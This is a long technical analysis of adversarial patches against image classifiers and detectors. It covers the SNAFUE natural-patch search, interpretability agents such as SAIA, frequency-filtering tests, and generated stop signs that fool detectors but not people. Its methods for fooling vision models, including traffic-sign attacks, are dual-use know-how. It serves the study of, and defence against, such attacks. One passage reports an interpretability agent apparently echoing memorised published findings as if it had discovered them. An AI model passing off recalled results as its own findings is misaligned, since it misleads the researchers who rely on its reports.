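The reported size of the photograph collection is 265,457, but the counts listed for its parts add up to 245,457. It includes the ImageNet validation photographs, the small photographs of TinyImageNet, and two collections of surfaces, objects and scenes. The images don't need labels.

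The researchers ran the patches and the photographs through ResNet18 and recorded the activations in its penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Each image's 512 activations form its embedding. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that this layer worked better than the other embeddings they tried. The photographs need embedding only once, so each new attack requires only new synthetic patches.

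The ten patches for one attack differ in ways that may have nothing to do with why they work. SNAFUE therefore gives less weight to activations that vary a lot among them. If activation $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over the ten patches, its weight is

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

The search then compares each photograph's embedding $u$ with each patch's weighted embedding $w \odot v$, in which every activation in $v$ is multiplied by its weight. The measure is cosine similarity:

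$$S(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot (w \odot v)}{\|u\| \, \|w \odot v\|}$$

For embeddings without negative numbers, like these, the result is 1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they have no active features in common.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and one patch had the embedding $(2, 1, 3)$. The third number is the largest, but it varies so much among the ten patches that its weight is 0. The other two have weights of 0.9 and 0.5, so the weighted embedding is $(1.8, 0.5, 0)$. A photograph with the embedding $(3, 1, 0)$ then has a similarity of almost 1.00, and one with $(0, 1, 3)$ has a similarity of 0.08. Without the weights, the first photograph would have a similarity of 0.59 and the second 0.85, so the second would rank higher.

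Casper and colleagues also multiply each patch's whole embedding by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the patch fooled the network. This should give the best patches more influence. But cosine similarity depends only on an embedding's direction, not its length, so in the published formulas the multiplication only eliminates the weakest of the ten patches, whose multiplier is 0.

SNAFUE then discards every photograph for which ResNet18 ranks the target class among its ten most likely answers. Without this filter, a search for objects that make the network mistake a photocopier for a printer would mostly return printers. From the remaining photographs, SNAFUE takes the 300 most similar to any of the synthetic patches.

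The researchers pasted each of these 300 at random positions into all 50 validation photographs of the source class, covering about 15% of each photograph. They kept the ten that most increased the network's confidence in the target class.

Making the synthetic patches takes most of the computing time. In a test on 100 random pairs of classes, the final photographs worked about equally well whether the researchers had made 4 synthetic patches or 64. Casper and colleagues think this is because the patches are redundant. Making only a few patches therefore saves computing time, but if the patches for one pair all exploit the same weakness, the search may miss others.

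### Results between similar classes

Casper and colleagues started with the nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and their own earlier paper. SNAFUE found photographs that worked for each of the nine. In most cases, the photographs showed features like those people had picked by hand, along with some nobody had reported.

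This supports the earlier interpretations, because the search never used the human descriptions. The search also worked on ResNet18, while people had found the bee attack on ResNet50 and the baseball attack on InceptionV1. The three attacks from Hernandez and colleagues are weaker evidence, since each had to work on only one source image.

The researchers then widened the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they chose the five other classes to which ResNet18 assigned the highest confidence when shown photographs of that class. This gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. Of these patches, 3,451 succeeded at least half the time, which is the 6.9% mentioned earlier. For 963 of the 5,000 pairs, or about 19%, at least one patch succeeded at least half the time.

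Some of the associations are hard to guess, even though they are easy to describe. Cats made the network classify photocopiers as printers and envelopes as cartons. Parallel lines pushed it towards "spatula", and red or orange cars pushed it towards "fiddler crab".

Pieces of target-class photographs did better, at 10.4%, but this comparison puts SNAFUE at a disadvantage because its search deliberately removes photographs that resemble the target class. A fairer comparison would be to screen 300 randomly chosen photographs that had passed the same filter and keep the best ten. Casper and colleagues did not report one, so it is unclear how much of SNAFUE's 6.9% comes from similarity to the synthetic patches and how much from keeping the best 10 of 300. If random photographs did nearly as well, the synthetic patches would be of little use for identifying which natural objects fool the network.

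### The gap between clothing and traffic

Attacks between unrelated classes had very different results. Casper and colleagues were interested in how a vehicle's vision system might fail to detect pedestrians, so they chose ten classes of clothing, such as "apron" and "trenchcoat", and ten connected with traffic, such as "fire engine" and "street sign". The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half the source images, but only 1 of the 1,000 natural patches did. Still, 54% of the natural patches fooled it on at least one source image.

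One possible explanation for this gap is that the synthetic patches depended on something that the natural photographs lack. This could be a hidden pattern, which an optimiser can build into a patch but which seldom occurs at full strength in photographs. It could also be a visible feature, such as a headlight, a bumper and red paint combined in an arrangement that no photograph contains.

Alternatively, suitable photographs may exist and the search missed them. The filter may have removed them, because a photograph of a red van is likely to have "fire engine" among its ten highest-ranked classes. The embeddings may also have been a poor guide, because they describe each patch when it fills the whole image. ResNet50's response to the crane-like "pufferfish" patch changed when the patch covered only part of an image.

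To check the second reading directly for a few pairs, an experimenter could skip the embeddings and the filter and paste every photograph in the collection into all 50 source images. This would take about 13 million classifications per pair, but that is feasible for a network as small as ResNet18. If many photographs fooled the network, the search failed to find them. If almost none did, the synthetic patches must contain something rare or absent in the whole collection.

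Even the second result would not show that what the natural patches lack is a hidden pattern. In Casper and colleagues' earlier experiments, whole photographs of the target class seldom worked as patches. If a photograph of a fire engine rarely makes the network classify an apron as a fire engine, we can't expect much from an object that merely resembles one. The natural patches' failure would count against a visible cause only if the experimenter knew that visible features of about the same strength usually work on these pairs.

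So the clothing results are at most weak evidence for hidden patterns. They show that SNAFUE is a poor test when the source and target classes are very different, because it would probably fail whether the synthetic patches worked through visible features or hidden ones.

### When the photographs do not give a clear answer

Casper and colleagues list five ways the search can fail. For example, the collection may not contain the feature that fools the network, or the search may miss it. In either case, the photographs found would not fool the network, but this would not show that the original patch worked through a hidden pattern.

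The photographs can also work for an uninteresting reason. In a search for patches that make a network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. The filter missed them because it checks only for the exact target class. The two kinds of elephant look similar to people, so the result reveals no surprising association. The filter could be extended to classes that people consider similar, but this would risk discarding more of the useful photographs.

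Sometimes the photographs have no obvious theme, as when the researchers looked for patches that make the network mistake a damselfly for a dragonfly. SNAFUE accepts a photograph if it resembles any one of the ten synthetic patches, so the ten photographs may fool the network through several different visible features, with only one or two examples of each. Alternatively, the network may be responding to a hidden pattern that all ten share.

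In the most instructive failure, SNAFUE found a coherent set of photographs that made ResNet18 classify a redbone as a vizsla, another reddish-brown breed of dog. Several showed brown animals, several showed eyes or noses, and several had green grass or a blue background. Casper and colleagues could not tell by looking which of these features mattered.

The experimenter needs photographs that show these properties in different combinations, such as a brown dog on a grey floor, a black dog on grass, and grass with no animal. More photographs chosen in the same way would not help if the same properties kept appearing together. The experimenter could start with the 300 screened photographs, because the search has already measured the effect of each one, and compare the average effects of those with and without brown fur, eyes, a nose or grass. This comparison could suggest which property to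 test, but it could not establish which one is responsible, because the search had selected all 300 for their similarity to the synthetic patches.

### Why the network should not choose its own test images

Even when the photographs SNAFUE selects share an obvious theme, that theme may not be what fools the network. ResNet18 computes its class scores from the embedding alone, so two images with the same embedding get the same scores, whatever their pixels contain. A high similarity between embeddings therefore means that a photograph affects the network much as the synthetic patch does, but not that both do so because of something a person can see.

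If the synthetic patch works through a hidden pattern that also occurs in nature, SNAFUE will tend to pick photographs that contain it. The screening step strengthens this tendency because it keeps the photographs that work best, regardless of why they work. The experiments with mislabelled images suggest that ordinary photographs do contain hidden patterns that predict a class. Because a fine texture often belongs to a particular kind of object, the ten photographs may all show that object and appear to confirm that the patch works through a visible feature.

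In the example of cats that make the network mistake photocopiers for printers, suppose the collection contains 2,000 photographs of cats. 100 of them have a fine texture that fools the network 60% of the time, and the others have no effect. SNAFUE could return ten cats that all have the texture, and anyone looking at them would conclude that cats cause the error.

A stricter test is to write down the description and collect a second set of photographs using only those words. Someone who has never seen the network's output could gather 50 pictures of cats from another source, and the experimenter would use all of them. In the example, about 5% of the new photographs would contain the texture, so the average success rate would be only $0.05 \times 60\% = 3\%$. If the visible cat were the cause, most of the new photographs should work, though probably not quite as well as the ten that SNAFUE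 selected for being effective.

The first collection can also be used for the opposite test, because some of the photographs most similar to the synthetic patches may contain no cat. If these fool the network as often as the photographs of cats do, the description "cat" leaves out at least part of the cause.

Casper and colleagues did not report a second set of photographs chosen from the descriptions alone. Their photographs show that unaltered natural images can mislead ResNet18 in consistent ways, which is useful for finding weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that the property a person names is the one that misleads the network. Choosing photographs from the descriptions alone would rule out a pattern that only a small share of cats have, but it would not settle the question if every cat's fur has the same fine texture.

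### Automatic captions

A second set also depends on a good description, and Casper and colleagues tried to produce such descriptions automatically too. For each of five sets of ten photographs, they used BLIP, a captioning model, to describe each photograph and then asked ChatGPT to summarise what the captions had in common.

| What people saw in the photographs | Automatic summary |
|---|---|
| Cats | Cats |
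| Young children | Children and babies |
| Black and white birds | Birds |
| Red or orange cars | Vehicles, mainly cars |
| Parallel lines | No clear common theme |

The summaries named the objects but left out the colours and the stripes. An experimenter who relied on the word "birds" might paste parrots and robins into the source images, see no effect, and reject the correct explanation, which is that the network mistakes black and white birds for killer whales. The researchers concluded that people were clearly better at this task than the two models together. The models date from 2022, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

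*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a standard way to explain individual features inside vision models, which is to caption the images that activate each feature most strongly. Some versions black out the image regions where the feature is inactive, or colour the regions where it is strongest.

Even a good caption can be too narrow if it describes only the most extreme images. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people to mark which images contained the concept in a neuron's automatic description. They then calculated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set, where 1 would be a perfect match. They tested 100 neurons in each of two networks.

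The best method chose the concept from a fixed list that best fitted the neuron's full range of activations. Its average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for MAIA, a language-model agent that runs its own experiments by generating and editing images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods like MAIA produce descriptions that are too specific because they focus too much on the strongest activations. The quality of these descriptions also varied more from neuron to neuron.

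SNAFUE's ten photographs are also the highest-ranked ones, so a description based only on them could be too specific as well. "A cat lying in a cardboard box" might fit all ten even if a photograph of any furry animal would fool the network.

### Agents that test and revise their explanations

Newer systems treat their first description as a hypothesis and test it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAIA, built around the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. SAIA receives a vision model and an object, such as a teddy bear, and tries to find what else in an image affects the vision model's score for that object. It can generate and edit images, and look up the real photographs with the highest scores.

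Once SAIA has an explanation, a separate copy of the language model uses it to describe ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator makes the images, and the vision model scores them. If the two groups' scores do not differ enough, SAIA examines the mismatches and starts again. In one run, it first concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. But the highest-scoring test images showed a child playing with a teddy bear, so SAIA changed its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

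To measure SAIA's accuracy, the researchers built 130 vision models with known biases. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if some attribute was missing. For example, a bird might score lower away from a beach than on one. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' scores better after more rounds. Another language model compared these explanations with those from three systems that do not revise their conclusions. For the models with strong biases, it judged SAIA's closer to the truth in 59% to 62% of cases. If the systems were equally good, the figure would be about 50%, so revision helped, but not by much.

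SAIA did worse when a model had two biases. In five models, the full score required both attributes, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both in four of the five. In another five models, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one of the five. Li and colleagues think SAIA probably stops once it has found one attribute that works.

This is a serious weakness for explaining adversarial patches. If the colourful balls and a hidden texture can each make the network mistake a bee for a fly, such a system could find the balls, confirm that they work, and never look for the texture. It would probably find the balls first, because it states its hypotheses in words and tests them with images generated from text.

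SAIA handled faulty tools better. The researchers corrupted half of its requests to the image generator so that it received unrelated pictures, and it detected the problem in 80% of these trials. It did worse on models with unexpected biases, such as a tie detector biased toward women. Li and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, with the language model tending to favor associations it learned in training.

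They also ran a version of the stricter test described above. After SAIA had found biases in two widely used vision systems, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, they used its verbal explanations to choose real photographs with and without the relevant attribute. According to those explanations, for instance, CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and YOLOv8 detects pedestrians partly by crosswalks.

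| System and object | Generated images: with attribute / without | Real photographs: with attribute / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference has the predicted direction in the real photographs, which is good evidence that the explanations are not just artefacts of the image generator. But the size of the effect changed a lot, shrinking from 0.06 to 0.01 for CLIP and wine glasses and growing from 0.03 to 0.15 for YOLOv8 and bikers. Generated images can therefore show whether an attribute matters, but they don't reliably measure how much it matters for real photographs.

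A simpler system shows that a concept can strongly activate a neuron yet explain little of what the neuron usually responds to. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to propose a concept for a neuron, generated five pictures of that concept, measured the neuron's activation and repeated this ten times. In one of the networks they tested, ResNet18, at the layer SNAFUE uses for its embeddings, pictures of the final concept activated the neuron more strongly than a random photograph 97% of the time. But the correlation between the description and the neuron's activations over the whole set of photographs was only about 0.06.

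On average, the repeated proposals supplied the winning concept for only a quarter of the neurons. For the rest, no proposal beat the ImageNet class names LINE had started with. The 97% is also partly due to the image generator, because the benchmark used the same one as LINE. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, it scored lower on this benchmark but still beat the other methods.

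An agent may also report an explanation it has read instead of one it has discovered. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in language models in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own experiments to work out what parts of a network do, and its answers often matched those of human experts. But the same model did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and answered in a single step. It also showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and could guess other findings from superficial clues.

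The published explanations were not always a reliable standard either. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in the 150 examples Haklay and colleagues checked, it attended most to the previous word or word fragment only 42% of the time.

The bee, the traffic light and the colourful balls have been in the literature since 2021, so a current language model may well have learned about them in training. If an agent proposed "round, coloured shapes" for that patch, its answer would be little evidence that its experiments had worked. A fairer test would use a newly trained network and a patch that nobody has described. It would judge the agent by whether its explanation predicts the effect of photographs chosen without using the agent or the network.

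## Removing the visible feature and the hidden pattern in turn

Editing the adversarial patch can separate a visible object from its fine detail, which pasting in a photograph can't do because the photograph brings in both. The experimenter removes only the fine texture from one copy of the patch and only the colourful balls from another, then measures how often each copy still fools the network.

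### Four versions of one patch

A complete test also needs the original patch and a version with neither the balls nor the texture, such as a plain square of the same average colour and brightness. This last version shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the bee. Suppose the experimenter inserts each version into bee photographs and gets these results (the numbers are invented).

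| Version of the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original, with balls and fine texture | 0.80 |
| Balls without the fine texture | 0.10 |
| Fine texture without the balls | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

Adding the texture raises the success rate by $0.65 - 0.02 = 0.63$ without the balls and by $0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$ with them, an average of 0.665. Adding the balls raises the rate by 0.08 without the texture and by 0.15 with it, an average of 0.115. In this example, the hidden texture causes most of the errors, and the balls that a person would name contribute little.

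The interaction measures how much the effect of one part depends on the other:

$$I = S_{both} - S_{balls} - S_{texture} + S_{neither}$$

Here it is $0.80 - 0.10 - 0.65 + 0.02 = 0.07$, so the two parts work almost independently.

The result is reversed for a second invented patch, even though its original version fools the network just as often, at a rate of 0.80. The rate is 0.70 with the balls alone, 0.06 with the texture alone, and 0.02 with neither. The average effect is 0.71 for the balls and 0.07 for the texture, with an interaction of 0.06, so the visible explanation would be right for this patch.

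The interaction matters more when each part's effect depends on the other. If the balls alone reach 0.08 and the texture alone 0.10, the patch works only with both, and the interaction is 0.64. If the balls alone reach 0.75 and the texture alone 0.70, either is enough, and the interaction is −0.63. In this second case, an experimenter who only removed the balls would see the rate fall from 0.80 to 0.70 and conclude that they hardly matter. Testing the balls alone would correct that mistake.

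Small interactions are hard to measure because they combine the errors of four success rates. With 200 different photographs for each version in the first example, the margin of error is about ±0.10, so an interaction of 0.07 could easily be due to chance.

A large interaction doesn't always mean that the network does more than add the effects of the two parts, either. Suppose the "fly" score has to rise by 5 points to overtake "bee", and the balls and the texture add 3 points each. Neither changes the answer alone, but together they do, so the success rates would show a large interaction. Recording the class scores as well as the answers would show that the two effects were only added.

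### Edits and their side effects

The difficult part is making the versions with only the balls or only the texture, because every available edit changes more than it should.

| Edit | What it should keep | What it also damages or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Large shapes and colours | Small objects, sharp edges and visible textures such as fur |
| Strong JPEG compression | Large shapes and colours | Fine visible detail, and it adds the edges of small square blocks |
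| Redrawing by hand | The object as the artist sees it | Lighting and realism, and it adds a drawing style |
| Regenerating from a description | The objects named in the description | Exact colours and arrangement, and it adds the image generator's own patterns |
| Reconstruction through an adversarially trained network | The features that network uses | Objects that network represents badly |
| High-pass filtering | Fine detail | Colour and contrast, though outlines often stay recognisable |
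| Scrambling small tiles | Texture and local colour | Any pattern larger than a tile, and it adds edges between tiles |
| Disguise | Whatever the attack needs | The attacker's freedom to arrange pixels |

The first five edits keep the visible feature, and the last three keep the rest. Blurring and high-pass filtering both rely on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes such as a blue sky, and high-frequency waves carry changes from one pixel to the next. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each image at a radius $r$ around the lowest frequency. If $z$ is the transformed image and $d(i,j)$ the distance of a wave from that centre, the low-frequency part is

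$$z_l(i,j) = \begin{cases} z(i,j) & \text{if } d(i,j) \le r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Reversing the transform turns $z_l$ into a blurred picture. The waves left out of $z_l$ make up the high-pass version. An experimenter should filter the patch at the size it will have in the final image, because shrinking it afterwards would remove more fine detail.

Redrawing an image removes hidden patterns more thoroughly than blurring it does. An artist who doesn't know the target class copies the balls, and most of what the artist doesn't notice disappears. Westerhoff and colleagues did much the same thing by replacing handwriting with typed words, which kept the letters but none of the pen strokes. But a network trained on photographs may respond weakly to any drawing.

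Regenerating the image from a written description gives a more photographic result. Someone writes "a pile of glossy coloured balls", an image generator makes 20 pictures from it, and the experimenter uses all 20. The description must not mention flies or insects, because the generator could then add features of the target class, including ones nobody notices.

Reconstruction uses the method behind the robust dataset. Some non-robust features survive it, and some of the visible features may be lost.

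Scrambling suits a patch whose objects are much larger than the repeating units of its texture. If each ball is 20 pixels across and the suspected texture repeats every 3 pixels, cutting the patch into tiles 8 pixels wide and shuffling them breaks up the balls but leaves most of the texture intact. The colours also remain, so the scrambled patch can't show whether the colours or the texture caused the error. Converting it to greyscale would help separate the two.

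Disguising a patch differs from the other edits because the experimenter has to make a new patch. Google's peace-sign patch kept much of the original's effectiveness without looking like a toaster, but it may have fooled the network in a different way. A disguised patch therefore shows that the visible feature isn't necessary for the wrong answer, but it doesn't show what caused the error in the original.

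The best protection against side effects is to use several edits for the same condition. Blurring, redrawing and regeneration damage different things. If all three reduce the success rate from 0.80 to about 0.10, a side effect of any one of them is much less likely to be the cause.

### Checking that the network still recognises ordinary objects

A fall in the success rate means little unless the network still recognises ordinary objects after the same edit. Suppose blurring cuts the success rate of the bee patch from 80% to 10%. If the network recognises 90% of ordinary ball photographs before the blur and 84% after it, the blur has left most of what the network needs to recognise a ball. If the figure falls to 20%, the blur has removed too much of what the network needs, even though people can still see the balls, and the test cannot show whether the patch worked through a hidden pattern.

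Filtering can greatly reduce the accuracy of object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, even on images that nobody has attacked. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled everyday objects, and tested it on 5,000 filtered images. Its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when the images kept only their low frequencies, and to 10.7% when they kept only their high ones. Yet in 1,684 of these images, the detector recognised some objects better without the high frequencies. Because an average can hide large changes for particular objects, the check should use objects like those in the patch, at the same size.

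*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, from tests of defences that try to find and remove adversarial patches. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but with it in place the system detected only 4% of ordinary traffic signs, so the lower success rate doesn't show that NutNet removed much of the cause. With another defence, NAPGuard, the system detected 97% of ordinary signs, and the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

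The versions that keep only the hidden pattern need a different check, because they are supposed to contain no recognisable objects. The experimenter can apply the same edit to a square of faint noise that fools the network but is invisible to people. If scrambling the tiles also stops this noise from fooling the network, a scrambled patch's failure to fool it is not evidence against a hidden pattern.

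Retraining the network on edited images can make it pass the check, but its behaviour is then weak evidence of why the original network made an error. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), a network trained with a blurring filter on its input still reached 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary network, because it had learned to classify images without the fine detail.

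The same design works for text classifiers, with a passage's meaning as the visible feature and its exact wording as the hidden pattern. Suppose an added sentence makes a classifier label a hostile film review as favourable. The experimenter can paraphrase the sentence to change its words but keep its meaning, then shuffle the original words to destroy the meaning. If ten paraphrases by different people all still fool the classifier and the shuffled versions don't, the meaning is probably the cause. If only the shuffled versions fool it, the classifier is probably reacting to particular words. The experimenter also has to paraphrase ordinary reviews and confirm their labels stay the same, because paraphrases tend to use more common words and can weaken the tone.

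### Hidden does not mean high-frequency

Blurring an image would be a much simpler test, but it doesn't reliably remove hidden patterns, because they aren't always made of fine detail. Two studies from 2019 made blurring seem promising. In one, Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. With only high frequencies, the images looked almost blank to people, but the networks still classified more than 50% of them correctly. With only low frequencies, the images looked like blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%. Fine detail that people hardly notice therefore contains a lot of information about the class, but the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on it, since the networks trained on fine detail had nothing else to learn from.

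Wang and colleagues presented eight CIFAR-10 photographs that an ordinary ResNet18 classified correctly both in their original form and with only their high frequencies kept. The low-frequency versions looked almost the same as the originals to people, but the network misclassified all eight. In these examples, the network relied on detail that people overlook, but the researchers selected them to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

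Another of their experiments supports the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each photograph, then tested them on complete photographs. When they split the images at a radius of 4, the low-frequency networks reached 61.7% accuracy and the high-frequency networks 20.0%, where guessing gives 10%. At a radius of 8 or 12, the high-frequency networks did no better than chance. The low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and colours, were much more useful for classifying normal photographs.

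Yin and colleagues already warned against treating adversarial examples as a purely high-frequency problem. The perturbations that fooled their normally trained CIFAR-10 network contained more high-frequency energy than natural images do. But the network was also sensitive to added waves at every frequency except the very lowest, so an attacker who could no longer use fine detail could easily switch to lower frequencies. For adversarially trained networks, the perturbations had much the same mix of frequencies as natural images.

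Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) report in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the dataset also affects which frequencies in a perturbation most influence a network's output. On CIFAR-10 these were mostly high, but on ImageNet and TinyImageNet they were low to middling, even with ordinary training. Maiya and colleagues also report that people can't see low-frequency perturbations in these larger images, whereas Wang and colleagues had assumed that people perceive the low frequencies.

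This matters for the bee patch because the network it fooled was trained on ImageNet. A hidden pattern in the patch could be a gentle variation in shading that survives blurring. If a blurred patch still fools the network, either the balls or the shading could be the cause. Redrawing the balls in flat colours would be a better test because it removes the shading at every frequency.

Maiya and colleagues also explain that running the opposite (high-pass) filter and comparing the results isn't enough, because low frequencies carry much of what identifies an object and removing them harms recognition with or without an attack. When they randomly dropped 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. An ImageNet patch that stops working after high-pass filtering may therefore have lost a hidden pattern,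 a visible object, or both.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the frequencies in a perturbation depend on both the dataset and the network's bias toward certain frequencies. On CIFAR-10, perturbations remained harmful after either a low-pass or a high-pass filter. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes earlier findings as contradictory and cites later work in which attacks on low and high frequencies together were more effective. So no fixed frequency cut-off separates visible features from hidden patterns.

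### Stop signs that people do not recognise

*Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest attempt to remove visible features and see what remains. The researchers asked three text-to-image diffusion models for stop signs with something wrong, such as a "blue stop sign" or a "square stop sign". They changed the shape, colour, text or pattern, or all four together, and generated 50 images for each combination. They then counted how many of the images each of five object detectors, all trained on COCO, identified as containing a stop sign.

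They also asked 82 people whether the object was in the image. Each person saw three images per prompt, and every image had fooled at least one detector. The table shows the average detection rate of the five detectors and, in the last column, the share of people's answers that were "yes".

| Feature changed | Detectors, DALL-E 2 | Detectors, Stable Diffusion 2 | Detectors, DeepFloyd IF | People, DeepFloyd IF |
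|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% | 11% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% | 25% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% | 8% |

In the best-known result, the detectors found a stop sign in 88% of the DeepFloyd IF images with altered text, but people did so only 7% of the time. Sato and colleagues conclude that diffusion models add features that people can't perceive but that detectors use.

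A simpler explanation, however, is that people may answer "no" because a sign reading "hello" doesn't tell anyone to stop, even if they can see that it is still a red octagon on a post and understand why a detector would make the mistake. Participants were also reluctant to say "yes" in general, doing so for only 65% of photographs of real stop signs. Ma and colleagues quote the question as asking about a "real" stop sign, which would make "no" even more likely for an obviously altered one. The 7% therefore measures how often people accepted the image as a genuine stop sign, not how often they saw a resemblance to one.

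Changing all four features tests hidden patterns better. Detection then fell from 95% to 6% for DALL-E 2, from 74% to 28% for Stable Diffusion 2, and from 98% to 32% for DeepFloyd IF. Detection would have stayed high if the generators' hidden patterns had been enough on their own, so most of it evidently depended on the features that the prompts changed.

Hidden patterns could explain the remaining detections, but so could other visible features. A blue square sign may still have a pale border, large centred letters, a metal post and a street behind it. Every prompt contained the words "stop sign", which could have led the generators to include such features. The generators may also have failed to follow part of a prompt, and Sato and colleagues didn't have people check every image.

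The researchers tried to separate hidden patterns from visible ones by training two ResNet50 classifiers, one on ordinary cropped COCO photographs and the other on "robustified" versions, which should contain mainly robust features. Both classified 93% of the unaltered generated stop signs correctly. When all four features had changed, the normal classifier still classified 78% of the images as stop signs, and the one trained on robustified photographs classified 61% that way.

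The gap of 17 percentage points suggests that non-robust features contributed. The 61% is more revealing because it comes from a classifier designed not to use those features, so visible leftovers could explain most of what the normal classifier recognised. The robustified training images may have kept some non-robust features, in which case hidden patterns would have contributed more than 17 points. They would have contributed less if robustified training had only made the classifier worse with unusual images.

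The gap between the robustified classifier and the normal one differs greatly between generators. For DALL-E 2, the robustified classifier recognised 34% of the altered images and the normal one 70%. For DeepFloyd IF, the figures were 92% and 98%. DeepFloyd IF made the images that people judged, so the evidence for hidden patterns is weakest for those images.

These classifiers also had to assign every image one of the COCO classes, and the only road sign among those is the stop sign. For a picture of any flat sign with letters on it, "stop sign" may be the closest class. This doesn't apply in the same way to the detectors, which can return no detections.

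Results for other objects show why the check on unaltered images is necessary. For fire hydrants, Sato and colleagues found a larger gap, as the normal classifier recognised 55% of the altered images and the robustified one 24%. But the robustified classifier also recognised fewer of the unaltered hydrants, 81% against 97%. For horses, it recognised only 26% of the unaltered images. The researchers found that the robustified training images no longer looked like real horses, so they drew no conclusion from that test.

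The study covers only part of the four-condition design. It has images with the visible features and images without most of them, both made from prompts that mention a stop sign. It lacks images made from the same prompts without the word "stop", such as "blue square sign with 'hello' on it". If detectors found stop signs in these just as often, the remaining visible features would be enough to explain the errors. If detection fell sharply while people saw no difference between the two sets, that would be good evidence for a hidden pattern. Plain drawings of red octagons would supply the fourth condition, a visible stop sign without anything the generator adds.

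### Later tests with generated signs

Detection rates also depend on the setting. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) took the altered stop signs that Sato and colleagues had released and placed them on a black background and in street scenes. The detector YOLOv5 generally found fewer stop signs in the street scenes. It identified one image as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene and missed it in another. Position also mattered much more for small images than for large ones. An experimenter comparing edited versions therefore has to use the same scenes, positions and sizes for all of them.

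Ma and colleagues made new altered signs with the same general approach and divided them by whether the word "STOP" appeared. Across eight detectors, the average detection rate was 45.8% with the word and 15.3% without it. People saw a stop sign in 68% of cases with the word and 26% without it. The word seems to help detectors as well as people, which doesn't fit well with the idea that detectors ignore the text and follow a hidden pattern. However, the images with the word may also have looked more like stop signs in other ways, which could explain the difference.

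Ma and colleagues then adjusted generated images to increase the detectors' response while discouraging an obvious resemblance to a stop sign. The average detection rate rose to 82.7%, but only 21% of people saw a stop sign, compared with 90% for ordinary stop signs. Without the part of the procedure that increases detection, the detection rate fell to 0.9%. The adjustment had added something that detectors respond to but most people don't take for a stop sign.

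They also removed one feature at a time from these adjusted images and checked by eye that it had gone.

| Feature removed | Detection rate | People who saw a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

The last row is stronger evidence for a hidden pattern than the earlier study's 6% to 32%, because someone had confirmed that the features were missing. But it rests on only three images for each kind of removal, and people can see features other than the four named. Removing the shape reduced detection more than removing the text did, although the text mattered most to people. The detectors and the people evidently relied on somewhat different visible features, which can cause surprising errors without any hidden pattern.

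To test defences, the researchers also compressed and blurred the adjusted images. Strong compression and blurring reduced the attack's success but did not eliminate it. So at least some of the effect doesn't depend on the finest detail and could come from a visible shape or a broad pattern of shading. Nobody has yet redrawn these images by hand to find out which.

### Statistical traces of an attack

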